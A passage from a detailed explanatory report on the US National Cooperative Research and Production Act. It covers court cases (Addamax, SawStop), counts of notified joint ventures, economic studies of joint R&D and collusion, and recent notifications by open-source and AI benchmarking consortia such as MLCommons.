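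The two sides then agreed that the judge would assume a violation and decide first whether it had hurt Addamax. After a twelve-day trial, he found that the assumed violation had not been a material cause of the company's losses. Addamax had entered a risky market late, with a product that was too expensive and too complex, and had begun losing customers before the consortium chose SecureWare.

The appeals court agreed in Boudin (1998), *Addamax Corporation v. Open Software Foundation, Inc.* Judge Boudin mentioned the consortium's registration under the Act but added that it had "no direct importance for the issues before us". He wrote that joint ventures are "rarely susceptible to per se treatment" unless they are complete shams, and that a venture producing a new product plainly might contribute to the economy. He also warned that joint ventures are not automatically legal, and thought a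 court could in principle condemn one for creating a high enough risk of harm for little benefit, without proof that the harm had happened.

The Act was unimportant in the case because both courts chose the rule of reason without section 4302, and Addamax won no damages for section 4303 to limit. It is also unclear whether the consortium's work qualified. In 1984 Congress excluded the production and marketing of products from the Act, with an exception for "proprietary information developed through such venture". The consortium's public notice described its planned output as "software or other proprietary information", which looks like an attempt to fit the exception. Whether an operating system for sale is proprietary information or just a product remained undecided. Congress made the question less important in 1993 by extending the Act to production.

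The consortium's case lasted seven years even though the defendants won, which shows how little a notification does to shorten a lawsuit. The case also illustrates the gap in section 4303, because most of the demand for Addamax's software came from government users. If the sponsors had raised the price of such software instead of lowering it, federal agencies that bought from them after the change in 1990 could probably have claimed treble damages.

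### SawStop and the table-saw makers

Another case involved a notified venture for safety research. In 1999, Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a system to reduce injuries when a hand touches a table saw's blade. He founded SawStop and began licensing talks with the large manufacturers. By January 2002, Ryobi had signed a preliminary agreement, and talks with Black & Decker and Bosch were under way. By June 2002, all of them had withdrawn.

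SawStop came to believe that the manufacturers had agreed to boycott its technology, fearing that if one of them adopted it, the others would look negligent in lawsuits over injured hands. In October 2001, at a meeting of their trade association, the Power Tool Institute, they had voted to pool test data and develop their own finger-sensing system. On 1 December 2003 the DOJ published a notice under the Act for the resulting venture. The venture aimed to develop technology for avoiding blade injuries, including "skin sensing systems" and blade brakes, and its members planned to share confidential information and patents.

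SawStop sued in 2014. The trial judge dismissed the whole complaint, but in 2015 the appeals court revived the boycott claim against Black & Decker, Bosch and Ryobi's group of companies. Judge Agee's opinion in *SD3, LLC; Sawstop LLC* drew a partial dissent. In a brief filed that October, Bosch (2015) quoted SawStop's lawyer as telling the judges that the venture's purpose was to carry out the manufacturers' basic policy, "don't take a license from SawStop". The law firm Reinhart, which defended some of the manufacturers, put the claim at $200 million before trebling.

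SawStop lost because it sued too late. Antitrust plaintiffs have four years to sue, and the company accepted that its injury dated from 2002. It argued that the manufacturers had hidden the boycott until 2010, when a former Ryobi engineer described the 2001 vote in another trial. The appeals court rejected this argument in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (Agee, 2018). SawStop's vice president had read the DOJ's notice in 2003, and Judge Agee called it "concrete evidence" that the manufacturers were working together for the purpose SawStop now complained of. Together with what the company already knew, the notice was enough to start the four-year period, which ended in 2007 at the latest.

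The members had filed the notice to limit damages, but its publication also helped to defeat the claim altogether, an effect that Congress had not provided for. A company with no other reason for suspicion might not lose its claim just because a notice appeared in the Federal Register. But Gass had watched the licensing talks collapse one after another, and in 2004 he told a newspaper that the manufacturers were colluding. He and his vice president were also lawyers.

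Judge Agee's discussion of what SawStop knew in 2003 is also in some tension with the Act. It relies on the published notice without addressing section 4305(g), which lets a defendant use such a notice only to claim the limit on damages, not to answer an antitrust claim. He could have said that the notice was evidence of SawStop's knowledge, not of whether the manufacturers had broken the law. But a defense based on the time limit for suing is still an answer to an antitrust claim, so another court might exclude the notice.

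If SawStop had sued in time and won, the limit on damages would have saved the manufacturers about $400 million before interest, if it applied. They met one condition, since the suit came long after the notification took effect. They might well have failed the other, that the loss result from conduct within the notification. They had disclosed a plan to develop safety technology, but SawStop complained of an agreement to refuse its licenses. Such an agreement would probably also fall under the exclusion on outside inventions or the catch-all. The Act could therefore have protected the companies' research project and still left them exposed to $600 million in damages for a boycott.

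### Why so few decisions

Counsel Stack lists six decisions that cite section 4301. Two are from the Addamax case and one is the 2018 SawStop ruling. The others are a 1987 ruling on the decree that broke up AT&T, a 1993 ruling in a suit against Visa, and a 2020 ruling in a suit against the city of Seattle. None of those three defendants was a research venture. The list may be incomplete, but it is unlikely to be missing many cases.

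The shortage of cases does not show that the Act has succeeded. Ventures that notify the government may rarely break the law, and Wright did expect the loss of treble damages to discourage private suits. But by Baxter's account, courts had not condemned joint research before 1984 either, so there was no wave of litigation for the Act to stop. Some disputes also end in settlements, which produce no court opinion. Two lawsuits with such different facts are almost no evidence of how often notified ventures misbehave or how many companies decided not to sue.

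With so few court decisions, the Act's text is the main guide on most of the questions that matter to a new venture. Neither case required a judge to decide how much data members "reasonably" need to exchange, whether a late notification counts, or which losses fall within a notification's scope. A company that wants certainty on these points before it signs has to draft cautiously or ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which would not bind a private plaintiff.

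## How many ventures have been notified since 1985, and by whom

Companies notified 1,046 joint ventures under the Act between 1985 and 2012. New filings peaked in 1995 and then fell steeply, to an average of about 15 a year after 2003. These figures count each venture once, no matter how many notices the DOJ later published about it.

The figures come from the Cooperative Research (CORE) database. Albert Link, an economist at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, began building it in 1985 with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Link (2021), in *Collaborative R&D and the National Research Joint Venture Database*, explains that he worked from Federal Register notices and treated the venture as the unit to count.

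### New ventures by year

The yearly figures in the table come from *Industrial technology alliances registered under National Cooperative Research and Production Act* (2006), part of Science and Engineering Indicators, the NSF's regular statistical report. The totals for the periods before and after were calculated by subtraction. *Research and Development*, a chapter of the same report, gives 913 ventures by the end of 2003, and Link gives 1,046 by the end of 2012. The subtraction works only if Link did not revise the counts for earlier years.

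| Year | New ventures |
|---|---|
| 1985–1993 | 389 (about 43 a year) |
| 1994 | 63 |
| 1995 | 115 |
| 1996 | 97 |
| 1997 | 45 |
| 1998 | 31 |
| 1999 | 50 |
| 2000 | 45 |
| 2001 | 26 |
| 2002 | 30 |
| 2003 | 22 |
| 2004–2012 | 133 (about 15 a year) |

CORE dates a venture by its notice in the Federal Register, so delays at the DOJ affect the yearly numbers. *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity* (Link, Paton and Siegel, 2001) reports two distortions in these numbers. The DOJ published 22 notices in February 1985, most of them for research that companies had begun before the Act existed, because Congress had given such ventures until 9 January 1985 to file. Ten years later, the DOJ unit that handles the notices closed for a reorganization from July to November 1995. It published 24 notices in December, just before the government sent its employees home for a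 month, so some ventures in the 1996 figure may belong in 1995. The peak is still clear, since 1995 and 1996 together had 212 new ventures and the next two years had 76.

The article *Collaborative R&D*, a late-1990s review of federal policy, gives 575 ventures for 1985 to 1994, while the CORE figures add up to 452. The higher count may include some notices that only reported changes to existing ventures. Congressman Brooks's figure of more than 300 by early 1993 fits the CORE figures better.

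### Notices since 2012

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the years after 2012. Searching the Federal Register for the Act's name returns many more notices than ventures, because the DOJ uses the same heading for new ventures and changes to existing ones. Ventures have 90 days to report each change of membership, so a consortium that admits members all year round has to file at least four times a year. In ten years it would generate about forty notices, but CORE would still count it as one venture.

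Several notices from 2026 reported changes in membership. In January the Federal Register printed three notices under the Act with consecutive document numbers, for America's DataHub Consortium, an institute for manufacturing with photonics (technology that uses light), and the Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle. The DataHub notice reported new members, according to PRIA's *America's DataHub Grows* (2026), a summary by a service that tracks federal rules. PRIA's *America's DataHub Consortium Welcomes 13 New Members to Research Team* describes another DataHub notice that added 13 more. The Blockchain Security Standards Council filed an update because, among other changes, a company from the Cayman Islands had joined. PRIA's *R Consortium Waves Goodbye to Key Research Members* describes a notice that reported only departures from a group that supports the R programming language.

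An update usually gives the date of the venture's original notification, so a researcher can separate new ventures from old ones by reading the notices. Counting search results mixes the two, and the count will tend to rise as long-running consortia accumulate, even if companies form fewer new ventures each year.

Publication delays still complicate counts by year. The Department of Justice published the Rapid Response notice on 20 January 2026, 197 days after the consortium filed on 7 July 2025. It took 65 days to publish a notice for the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences group that filed on 20 January 2026. Both notices missed the 30-day deadline. The delays do not postpone the consortia's protection, but counting by publication date puts the Rapid Response filing in the wrong year.

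### The reports Congress ordered

When Congress extended the Act to production, it required the Attorney General to report to the two judiciary committees every year for six years (reprinted in the US Code's *Disclosure of joint venture*, 1994). Each report had to list the newly notified ventures, with their purposes and members, and any antitrust cases that the DOJ or the FTC had brought that year over a notified venture, regardless of when the venture had filed.

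Every three years, the Attorney General also had to describe the technologies that production ventures most often pursued, and how well American industry was competing in them. Three other reports, due after one, three and six years, had to cover foreign antitrust law. If foreign companies had disclosed their nationality in a notification, these reports had to explain how their home countries treated American businesses in production ventures. This would have helped a court apply the equal-treatment test in section 4306.

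Section 4305 requires the agencies to publish a notice for each venture but not a yearly total, so most of what is known about the numbers comes from one economist's database, CORE. CORE records who filed but not whom the government later sued. For that reason, the annual list of cases would be the most useful part of the agencies' reports today, but the duty to report ended in 1999.

*Collaborative R&D* reports that DOJ data showed only three joint production ventures since the 1993 amendments, but it does not settle how to interpret that figure. Some companies may have described their production as research to avoid the conditions on location and nationality. Even so, three filings in several years is very few for a change that Brooks had presented as a way to save American industries. This suggests that Congressman Synar was right to doubt that companies needed the help.

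### Who files

Most ventures came from manufacturing. CORE assigns an industry to 446 of the 524 ventures that companies registered from 1994 to 2003, and two-thirds of these belong to four industries:

- electrical equipment and appliances, with 101 ventures;
- transportation equipment, with 85;
- chemicals, including pharmaceuticals, with 56;
- computers and electronics, with 55.

The oil and coal products industry and the telecommunications industry had 43 ventures each. The mix of industries changed as the number of new ventures fell. Makers of electrical equipment registered 31 ventures in 1995 and only 3 in 2003. Computer and electronics companies accounted for 19 of the 52 new ventures in 2002 and 2003, compared with 36 of 472 in the previous eight years.

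Of the 913 ventures registered by 2003, 133 (15 percent) had an American university as a member and 111 (12 percent) had a federal laboratory. Ventures with a federal laboratory tended to have more members than others, and larger ventures were also more likely to include a foreign member. In 2014 Link began a survey that eventually covered 117 of the 1,046 notified ventures. About a third of these gave a reason for including a university (38) and about a third gave a reason for including a foreign company (37). The university share is about twice that in the full database up to 2003. Later ventures may have worked with universities more often, or ventures with universities may have been more willing to answer. The foreign share is therefore a rough guide at best.

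CORE counts a project between two companies the same as a consortium with hundreds of members. This matters more now that some of the most frequent filers are consortia formed to do business with federal agencies. An agency signs one agreement with the consortium and then invites its members to propose projects, so it does not have to negotiate a full contract with each of them. America's DataHub works this way with the NSF's own statistics center, which wants new ways to combine and analyze data. The Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle does the same with the federal agency that funds the development of vaccines and treatments for public health emergencies.

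Companies can join such a consortium whenever they want to compete for its projects, so its membership keeps changing and it has to keep filing. Many members will never do research together, and some may bid against each other. Notification also seems to help them less than it helps most filers, because their customer is the federal government, and the limit on damages probably does not cover the government's own claims.

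### Why new filings fell

Link and colleagues tried to explain the fall after 1995 with a statistical model of the number of new ventures each month from March 1985 to December 1998. They found that filings rose when the American trade balance in advanced technology got worse. They reason that companies turn to domestic rivals for help when foreign competitors threaten all of them, and perhaps expect the government to be more lenient at such times. By this account, filings fell because American companies had become more competitive and had less need of each other. The American share of world high-technology markets grew from 29.2 percent in 1994 to 37.5 percent in 1998.

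Their other explanation is the Advanced Technology Program, in which the Commerce Department paid part of the cost of risky industrial research. The program made its first awards in March 1991, and a statistical test indicated that the relationship between filings and the other variables changed around that December. The model's estimate of how strongly filings responded to the trade balance was about eleven times larger after the change than before. Link and colleagues concluded that the program had encouraged companies to do more joint research, and that filings dropped when its budget fell from $512 million in 1995 to $212 million in 1998.

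The test shows when something changed, but not what caused it. Link and colleagues considered three possible causes and chose the program because the other two, Clinton's election and the 1993 amendments, came after December 1991. The program could also have raised the count in a simpler way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration* (1998) required a joint venture that won an award to notify the DOJ and the FTC, and the program released no money until it had received copies. The rules of a successor program, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Joint venture registration*, contain the same condition. If that condition also applied in the early 1990s, some ventures filed in order to receive a grant, and a smaller budget would have reduced filings even if companies did as much research together as before.

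This effect is limited. The program funded 195 joint ventures up to fiscal year 2002, about 16 a year, while CORE had recorded 891 ventures by the end of 2002, so the condition could account for about a fifth of all filings. Losing all of these ventures would probably not explain the fall from 115 new ventures in 1995 to 31 in 1998, although the program may have made more awards than usual in the years when its budget was largest.

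The evidence on how the business cycle affects filings is weaker still. Link and colleagues expected companies to share research when money was short. They found instead that filings rose with industrial production, but this result disappeared when they allowed for the Advanced Technology Program. *Research and Development* cites a 2002 paper by the same three economists among studies that found the opposite pattern, with more alliances when the economy is slow. The data cover only fourteen years, and some variables were measured only once a year, so it is hard to have much confidence in either result.

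### Joint research that nobody notified

Companies may instead have kept working together but stopped filing. A second database, which researchers at Maastricht compile from newspapers and trade journals, supports this. It covers technology alliances worldwide, whether or not anyone notified them. It recorded 674 new alliances in 1995, 483 in 2000 and a record 695 in 2003. New ventures in CORE fell from 115 to 45 to 22 in the same years. The Maastricht figures include many alliances without an American member, and they miss some small companies and anything the press did not report. But alliances between American companies were the largest group in most years, and they seem unlikely to have collapsed while the total grew.

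Part of the difference may come from a shift between industries. Biotechnology accounted for 53 percent of the Maastricht alliances in 2003, yet the chemical industry, which includes pharmaceuticals, registered only two ventures in CORE that year. A typical biotechnology alliance joins a small company with a promising molecule and a large one that can pay for the trials. The two often do not compete, so they face little antitrust risk that a notification could reduce.

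Companies elsewhere may have decided that filing was not worth the trouble. Link and colleagues mention the possibility that the Act's incentives had become too weak to encourage joint research, although they think their results point to other causes. It seems plausible, though, that the incentives had become too weak to encourage filing. A lawyer who saw no suits against unnotified ventures in the 1990s had less reason to recommend filing than one who read the warnings of 1984.

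For the same reason, the registry is a poor measure of how much joint research companies do. *Research and Development* calls trends in CORE "illustrative only" because the registry was not designed to be a complete count. The registry can also overstate joint research, since a company can file because its lawyer is cautious or a grant requires it, and then do very little. CORE has no data on how much the members spent or what they produced. It also does not record when a venture ended, so the number of notified ventures that still exist is unknown.

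## Whether notified ventures raised research or helped firms collude

Economists can see from the filings which companies did research together, and roughly when. There are theoretical reasons to expect members of notified ventures to innovate more, and to compete less, than other companies. Economists have looked for signs of either effect by matching the names in the filings to company accounts.

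### Why companies may do more research together

When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, competitors often learn part of the method by hiring its engineers or taking its product apart. The company pays for all of the research but gets only part of the benefit, and what its competitors learn makes them stronger. Each company therefore has a reason to spend less on research and wait for the others' discoveries.

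*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) provides the standard model of this problem. In it, two companies sell the same product. Each first chooses how much cost-cutting research to do, and then how much to produce. A fixed share of each company's cost saving, called the spillover, passes to the other for free. If they choose their research budgets together, each considers what its discoveries are worth to the other.

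Suppose that the price in dollars is 100 minus the number of units the two companies sell, in millions. A unit costs $50 to make before any research. A company can cut its own unit cost by $10 if it spends $100 million on research, or by $20 if it spends $400 million, and 80 percent of the saving leaks to the other company. The model's formulas then give these results:

| What the companies do together | Research spending, each | Cost per unit | Price | Profit, each |
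|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $77 million | $34 | $56 | $404 million |
| Research only | $244 million | $22 | $48 | $434 million |
| Research and output | $357 million | $16 | $58 | $525 million |

Joint research triples each company's research spending, and customers pay $8 less. If the two companies also agree on how much to produce, they spend even more on research because they keep more of the gain, but customers then pay more than if the companies had never cooperated.

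The result depends on how much of each company's research leaks to the other. With a spillover of 20 percent instead of 80, joint planning would cut each company's research spending from $173 million to $63 million and raise the price from $56 to $60. When little leaks, research mostly helps a company take sales from its competitor, which partners maximizing their combined profit have no reason to do. In the model, joint planning raises research only if the spillover exceeds one half. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected a misprint in the original article that had obscured part of this result, and confirmed that companies working separately do the most research when spillovers are small.

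The model holds the spillover fixed, but a real venture can raise it. If the two companies share everything they learn, each spends $400 million and the price falls to $40. Members who pool their results can do far more good than members who only agree on budgets. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's correction adds that basic research probably spills over more than applied development, which is an argument for protecting early research first, as Congress did in 1984.

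Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008) found that the spillover must be higher for joint research to beat separate research when companies compete by setting prices rather than quantities. They call their analysis "very partial".

### Why it can also help them collude

Colluding companies have to stop each other from cheating, and a joint laboratory can help them do it. Suppose the two companies in the example coordinate both research and output, and one secretly produces more than it promised. It earns about $636 million that year instead of $525 million, a gain of about $110 million. Its partner finds out and competes normally for the next year. If the joint research continues, the cheater earns $434 million, which is $91 million less than if both had kept the agreement, so cheating was still profitable overall. If the partner also suspends the joint research, the cheater earns $404 million,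 a loss of $121 million, which is more than it gained by cheating. The threat to suspend the research is then enough to keep both companies to their agreement on output.

*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) describes two other mechanisms that theorists have proposed. Companies that share research end up with similar costs, which makes an agreement on prices more stable, and joining a venture can signal willingness to cooperate elsewhere. Some models predict the opposite, including one cited in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2022), in which companies that develop a product jointly find it harder to collude on selling it.

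### Members' market shares

Duso and colleagues used market shares to look for collusion because they had no data on prices or costs. A company that cuts its costs through research can sell more, so its share should rise. A group that colludes holds back output to raise the price, and competitors outside the group expand, so the group's share should fall. A fall suggests that collusion outweighed any savings. The test misses collusion when the savings were large enough to hide it, or when the whole industry colluded and there were no outsiders to gain share.

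The study started from 785 ventures notified between 1985 and 1999, with 5,755 business members. It could match 1,013 of these members to Compustat, a database of accounts of publicly traded companies, and compared them with other companies in the same industries. Members were very different from non-members to begin with, holding on average about 151 patents, after discounting older ones, compared with about 4 for non-members. The statistical model therefore allowed for each company's earlier market share, research spending and permanent characteristics, and used its size and patents to help predict whether it would join.

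Duso and colleagues also measured each company's network, the share of its competitors that it met in at least one notified venture. Many large companies belonged to several ventures at once, so looking at a single venture can be misleading. In 1999 Chevron met 9 of its 31 competitors through its ventures, but no more than 5 in any one venture. The economist Nicholas Vonortas had argued that companies that meet in several projects can punish each other more effectively.

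| Type of participation | Change in market share over three years |
|---|---|
| Any venture | +0.2 percentage points (not significant) |
| Ventures without a competitor | +3.4 points |
| Ventures with at least one competitor | –0.2 points (not significant) |
| Small network of competitors | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Medium network of competitors | –0.9 points (weakly significant) |
| Large network of competitors | –2.8 points |

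Companies that did research with non-competitors gained market share, which fits the idea that they became more efficient. Companies in large networks of competitors lost market share. Duso and colleagues estimated that this loss begins when a company's network includes more than 18 percent of its competitors. Of the 678 companies that had joined ventures with competitors, 198 exceeded that threshold at some point. In computer manufacturing, 16 of 34 companies were above it in 1991.

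A large group might also lose market share because it is hard to manage. Duso and colleagues checked this by looking at companies with many noncompeting partners, and found that these companies gained market share. The check works only if competitors are no harder to manage as research partners than other companies, which is doubtful because a company has more reason to hold back its best people and ideas from a competitor.

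The definition of a competitor is another weakness. Duso and colleagues used standard industry codes, and the typical industry in their data had 34 companies. They note that European merger cases suggest about ten companies in a real market, so some of the companies they counted as competitors probably did not compete. They think this makes their estimates too low, but it also makes the 18 percent figure hard to apply to a particular venture. The figure counts companies rather than sales, so a network of two giants could fall below it while a network of many small firms exceeds it. Companies may also join many ventures because they are already losing customers, and the statistical controls can only partly rule this out.

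The journal version, *Collusion through Joint R&D* (2014), also concludes that large networks of direct competitors are conducive to collusion. On this evidence, most ventures do not look harmful, but a minority of companies that meet a large part of their industry through them may be colluding.

### The 1993 leniency policy

Sovinsky studied the question using a change in the DOJ's leniency policy for companies that confess to price fixing. Under the policy, the first company to report a cartel escapes criminal charges. In August 1993 the DOJ made leniency automatic if it had not yet begun an investigation and possible if it had, and extended it to the company's directors, officers and employees. A year later it let individuals apply on their own. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

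The change made collusion riskier, because any partner could now confess first and leave the others to pay the fines. It did not make research less valuable. Sovinsky reasons that if companies then became less willing to join research ventures, some must have valued the ventures partly as a way to collude. The study began as a working paper by Goeree and Helland with the same title; Michelle Goeree now publishes as Michelle Sovinsky.

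She matched ventures notified from 1986 to 2001 to Compustat and estimated how likely a company was to join each venture open to it in each year. She concentrated on three industries in which competitors often belonged to the same ventures and had faced antitrust suits:

| Industry | Average fall in the chance of joining | Range across market definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and semiconductors | 41 percent | 21 to 90 percent |
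| Telecommunications | 34 percent | 20 to 94 percent |
| Petroleum refining | 33 percent | 24 to 54 percent |

These are relative changes in small probabilities. Before 1996, for example, a long-distance telephone company had a 5.8 percent chance of joining any one venture in a given year, and the policy reduced this to roughly 4 percent.

When Sovinsky tested other years as the date of the policy change, the effect mostly disappeared. The policy also had no significant effect on companies' research spending or patents, which supports her assumption that it worked through collusion. In most of the markets she studied, the fall was larger for ventures whose members held more of the market. She also points to a cartel in computer memory chips. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing prices and paid more than $732 million in fines, while Micron, which had sought leniency,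 paid none. These companies had belonged to various research ventures, including Sematech, the semiconductor industry's research consortium.

The example shows that research partners sometimes fix prices, but not that they used the research to do it. The statistical result is also less certain than its large percentages make it seem. Sovinsky acknowledges that other events of the mid-1990s, such as the internet boom and the reorganization of telephone companies, could have affected firms' decisions to join. She also had to guess when each venture ended, and used the year its last new member joined. Her data leave out many foreign companies, including the state-owned oil producers, and the results for petroleum are weaker than the others.

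The choice of date is a problem too. She uses the 1993 change for telephone companies and the period after 1995 for the other two industries, because joining fell in each industry at those times. She explains that a regulated industry may have reacted faster, but total filings did not peak until 1995. The false dates she tried make it less likely that the result is a coincidence of timing, but they cannot rule out the effect of some other event that affected computing in 1995.

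The most important qualification is that, across all industries, the policy reduced the chance of joining by only 1.5 to 4 percent, or 2 to 5.5 percent for ventures among competitors. Companies in this larger sample also became relatively more willing to join ventures with a high combined market share, the opposite of what her explanation predicts, although she warns that her measure of market power is hard to compare across industries. An earlier version of the study, also called *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, put the average drop at 30 percent, so the estimate has changed with the analysis.

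Her results are therefore good evidence that collusion played some part in three industries with a record of antitrust trouble. She chose those industries because of that record, so the results are a poor guide to ventures in general.

### Research spending, patents and reasons for joining

There is less evidence on whether ventures increased research, as Congress wanted. Duso and colleagues found that companies spent more on research after joining ventures without competitors. They mention this in a footnote without giving the size of the increase, and report no such result for ventures among competitors. In most of Sovinsky's estimates, companies that belonged to more ventures spent a smaller share of their sales on research.

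Neither pattern shows whether the ventures worked. A company that stops duplicating its partner's experiments can spend less and learn more, and one that spends more may have joined a venture because it already planned to expand its research. Members also hold far more patents, but that doesn't show the ventures worked either. Duso and colleagues treat patents as a reason for joining, since companies that are good at research get more out of their partners' results.

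The leniency policy made companies in Sovinsky's three industries less likely to join ventures, but their research spending and patents did not change measurably. This may mean that the ventures they avoided would not have added much research, an implication Sovinsky does not discuss. However, her test may be too weak to detect a decline, because each company joined only a few ventures and large companies do most of their research alone.

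Other work comes closer to explaining why companies join. The Maastricht researchers' survey of 4,182 technology alliances found that the most common reasons were access to a market, complementary technology, faster innovation and shared research. The survey was not limited to notified ventures, and companies were unlikely to give collusion as a reason. Hagedoorn, Link and Vonortas found in 2000 that differences in size between companies, and how well their products complement each other, affect whether they take part. Sovinsky adds that larger companies and those shorter of cash than the other members were more likely to join. These findings fit the view that companies join to get money and skills they lack.

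According to Sovinsky, a 1988 study by Scott of all filings in an 18-month period found that joint research may have made markets less competitive. The study covers the Act's first years, when many filings were for older ventures. A 2007 study of the semiconductor industry by Gugler and Siebert found that research ventures raised members' market shares by about half a percentage point, with no difference from mergers. Duso and colleagues point out that this average could hide a mix of good and bad ventures, as their own average did.

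In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Suetens found that cooperation on research made it easier for competitors to collude on price. An experiment avoids the problem that companies choose their own partners. But unlike company executives, its players have no lawyers advising them and do not risk prison for colluding.

### Where the studies agree, and where they clash

Sovinsky, like Duso and colleagues, found that notified ventures had little visible effect on competition when averaged over all industries, and that the danger was greatest where members made up a large part of their market. Both also found signs of collusion among computer makers and oil refiners. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both used the same federal filings and the same database of company accounts. But their methods are quite different, so a flaw in one would not necessarily affect the other.

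Sovinsky suggests that antitrust authorities look harder at ventures in concentrated industries and use the members' combined market share as a rule of thumb, as they do for mergers. Duso and colleagues want the authorities to examine the effects of large networks of competitors rather than apply a fixed rule to all research ventures. The DOJ could map these networks from the notifications it receives, but its staff review each venture separately.

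Sovinsky disagrees more directly with Link, Paton and Siegel, who attributed the fall in filings to trade and a federal research subsidy and did not consider the leniency policy. Her result for all industries suggests that they were right to look elsewhere for the main cause. New ventures fell by almost three-quarters between 1995 and 1998, and a policy that made companies at most a few percent less likely to join could explain only a small part of that. In her three industries, the effects of the policy and the subsidy are harder to separate because the subsidy was shrinking in the same years.

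### The Act or joint research in general?

None of these studies isolates the effect of the Act. Duso and colleagues compared members of notified ventures with companies that had joined none, and Sovinsky compared the years before and after a change in criminal enforcement. Both studied joint research among companies that filed. Measuring the Act's effect would require knowing what the same companies would have done without it, but the filings begin only after Congress passed it.

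Comparing notified ventures with similar ones that never filed would come closer, but it could show at most what the limit on damages adds, since the rule of reason does not depend on filing (although both studies say it does). The comparison would also have to allow for why companies file. Those with the most to fear from an antitrust suit gain the most from notifying, so notified ventures may include a higher share of risky arrangements than joint research in general. Some of the companies that Duso and colleagues counted as outsiders may also have had research partners without telling the government.

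Even if the findings on collusion are correct, the Act may not have made it worse. The Act does not protect price fixing, so it could have encouraged collusion only indirectly, by bringing together competitors who would otherwise have stayed apart. The size of this effect depends on how many ventures exist only because of the Act, which nobody knows. MCC and the many ventures that companies announced before 1984 suggest the number is modest.

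## Notifications by open-source, benchmarking and AI consortia

Some groups that still file regularly under the Act write open-source software or test AI systems, and the largest AI companies belong to several of them. Google, Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft and Amazon have joined MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems and has kept its notification up to date since 2020. Web searches found no notification by the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body whose members include those four companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

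### Software and AI groups that have filed

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. Companies that depend on a program often pay for its upkeep through a non-profit foundation, and several foundations have notified the agencies:

- The Node.js Foundation supported Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. It filed on 17 August 2015, and the Department of Justice published its notice six weeks later. The foundation had filed at least five updates by the end of October 2017.
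- The OpenJS Foundation took over from it after a merger with another JavaScript group in 2019. At least five notices appeared under the new name between March 2020 and March 2026. Amazon's cloud-computing business was one of four members who joined in the January 2026 update, according to PolicyRisk's *OpenJS Foundation Boosts Ranks with AWS and Fresh Faces* (2026), a computer-written summary.
- The R Consortium supports R, a programming language for statistics. The Department of Justice was publishing notices about it by August 2016. Google, Oracle and the drug company Genentech have since left, as Govly's *Notice of Membership Changes in R Consortium, Inc. (No Procurement Involved)* (2026) reports.
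- The Rust Foundation supports the programming language Rust. It filed on 14 April 2022, and the Department of Justice published its most recent known update in March 2026.
- The AI Infrastructure Alliance is a group of companies that sell tools for building and running AI systems. It filed on 5 January 2022, and the Department of Justice published the notice on 10 March. At least seven updates followed. Weights and Biases, whose software tracks the training of AI models, joined in one of them.

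This list of confirmed examples is incomplete. The Department of Justice also published a notice for the Bytecode Alliance Foundation, another software group, in January 2026.

The AI Infrastructure Alliance may have missed the 90-day deadline for reporting a change in membership. It filed one update on 26 October 2023 and the next on 6 December 2024, 407 days later. In the second, it reported several departures, including those of the German AI company deepset and a department of a Turkish university (Department of Justice, 2025). The notice does not give the dates of the departures, so the Alliance may have reported them all on time. But if any member left before 7 September 2024, the report was late, and a plaintiff could argue that the whole group had lost its limit on damages. The Alliance could reply that reporting a departure late does little to mislead anyone, since the public list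 still included everyone who took part. Wright's account of the conference committee's view concerns new members whom a venture fails to disclose, so it does not settle whether late reports of departures have the same effect.

### What MLCommons does and how it described itself

MLCommons publishes tests that buyers use to compare AI products from competing companies. Its best-known tests, MLPerf, measure how fast a computer system can train or run an AI model. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which scores chatbots on how safely they respond to hazardous requests. Chipmakers would have little faith in a speed test written by one competitor alone, so the tests are useful only if competitors meet regularly to write them together.

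MLCommons filed its notification on 15 September 2020, and the Department of Justice published the notice two weeks later. The notice lists 46 parties: 41 companies, four universities and one individual. The companies include NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which sell competing chips, as well as Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

The notice gives these areas of planned activity:

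- advancing the science of machine learning and increasing its positive impact on society;
- joint research and development "in connection with the measurement and validation of machine learning";
- publishing the results and providing other resources to scientists and the public;
- "those other activities which the Board of Directors may from time to time approve".

MLCommons had good reason to describe its tests as research. The Act's testing purpose covers only a venture's own products, and MLCommons tests chips and chatbots that its members and others make separately. Measuring how fast a computer trains a model fits the definition of research well. A venture in which AI labs tested each other's models could also describe its tests as research.

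Describing its work as research also made it easier for MLCommons to admit foreign members. Alibaba, Inspur and the phone maker OPPO, all based in China, were founding parties. Huawei joined in 2021 (Department of Justice, 2021) and had left by the end of 2023. If MLCommons had been a production venture, it would have had to prove that Chinese law treats American companies equally to keep the limit on damages.

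Open-source foundations are in a less secure position here because they produce software that people use. A plaintiff could claim that releasing finished software is production, and that the conditions on location and nationality therefore apply. The Rust Foundation, for example, had a Chinese member, the computer company xFusion Digital Technologies, whose departure the Department of Justice (DOJ) reported in an update filed in October 2025. The DOJ calls these ventures a "group research project" in its notices, but the phrase is standard wording and a court would not have to follow it.

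### How members join

MLCommons has open membership and reports in batches which members have joined or left. By March 2026 the DOJ had published at least 24 of these updates, or about one every twelve weeks.

This schedule follows from the 90-day rule. Between July 2021 and November 2023, MLCommons filed every 70 to 84 days, so it reported all new members on time, whenever they joined. It has since left less margin. The last two updates that the Department of Justice had published by March 2026 were filed 91 days apart, on 30 October 2025 and 29 January 2026. A change would have missed the deadline only if it happened on 30 October, too late to be included in that day's filing.

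The updates also show how the membership has changed:

| Notice published | Companies and other organizations added | Individuals added | Members who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 5 | 16 | 13 |
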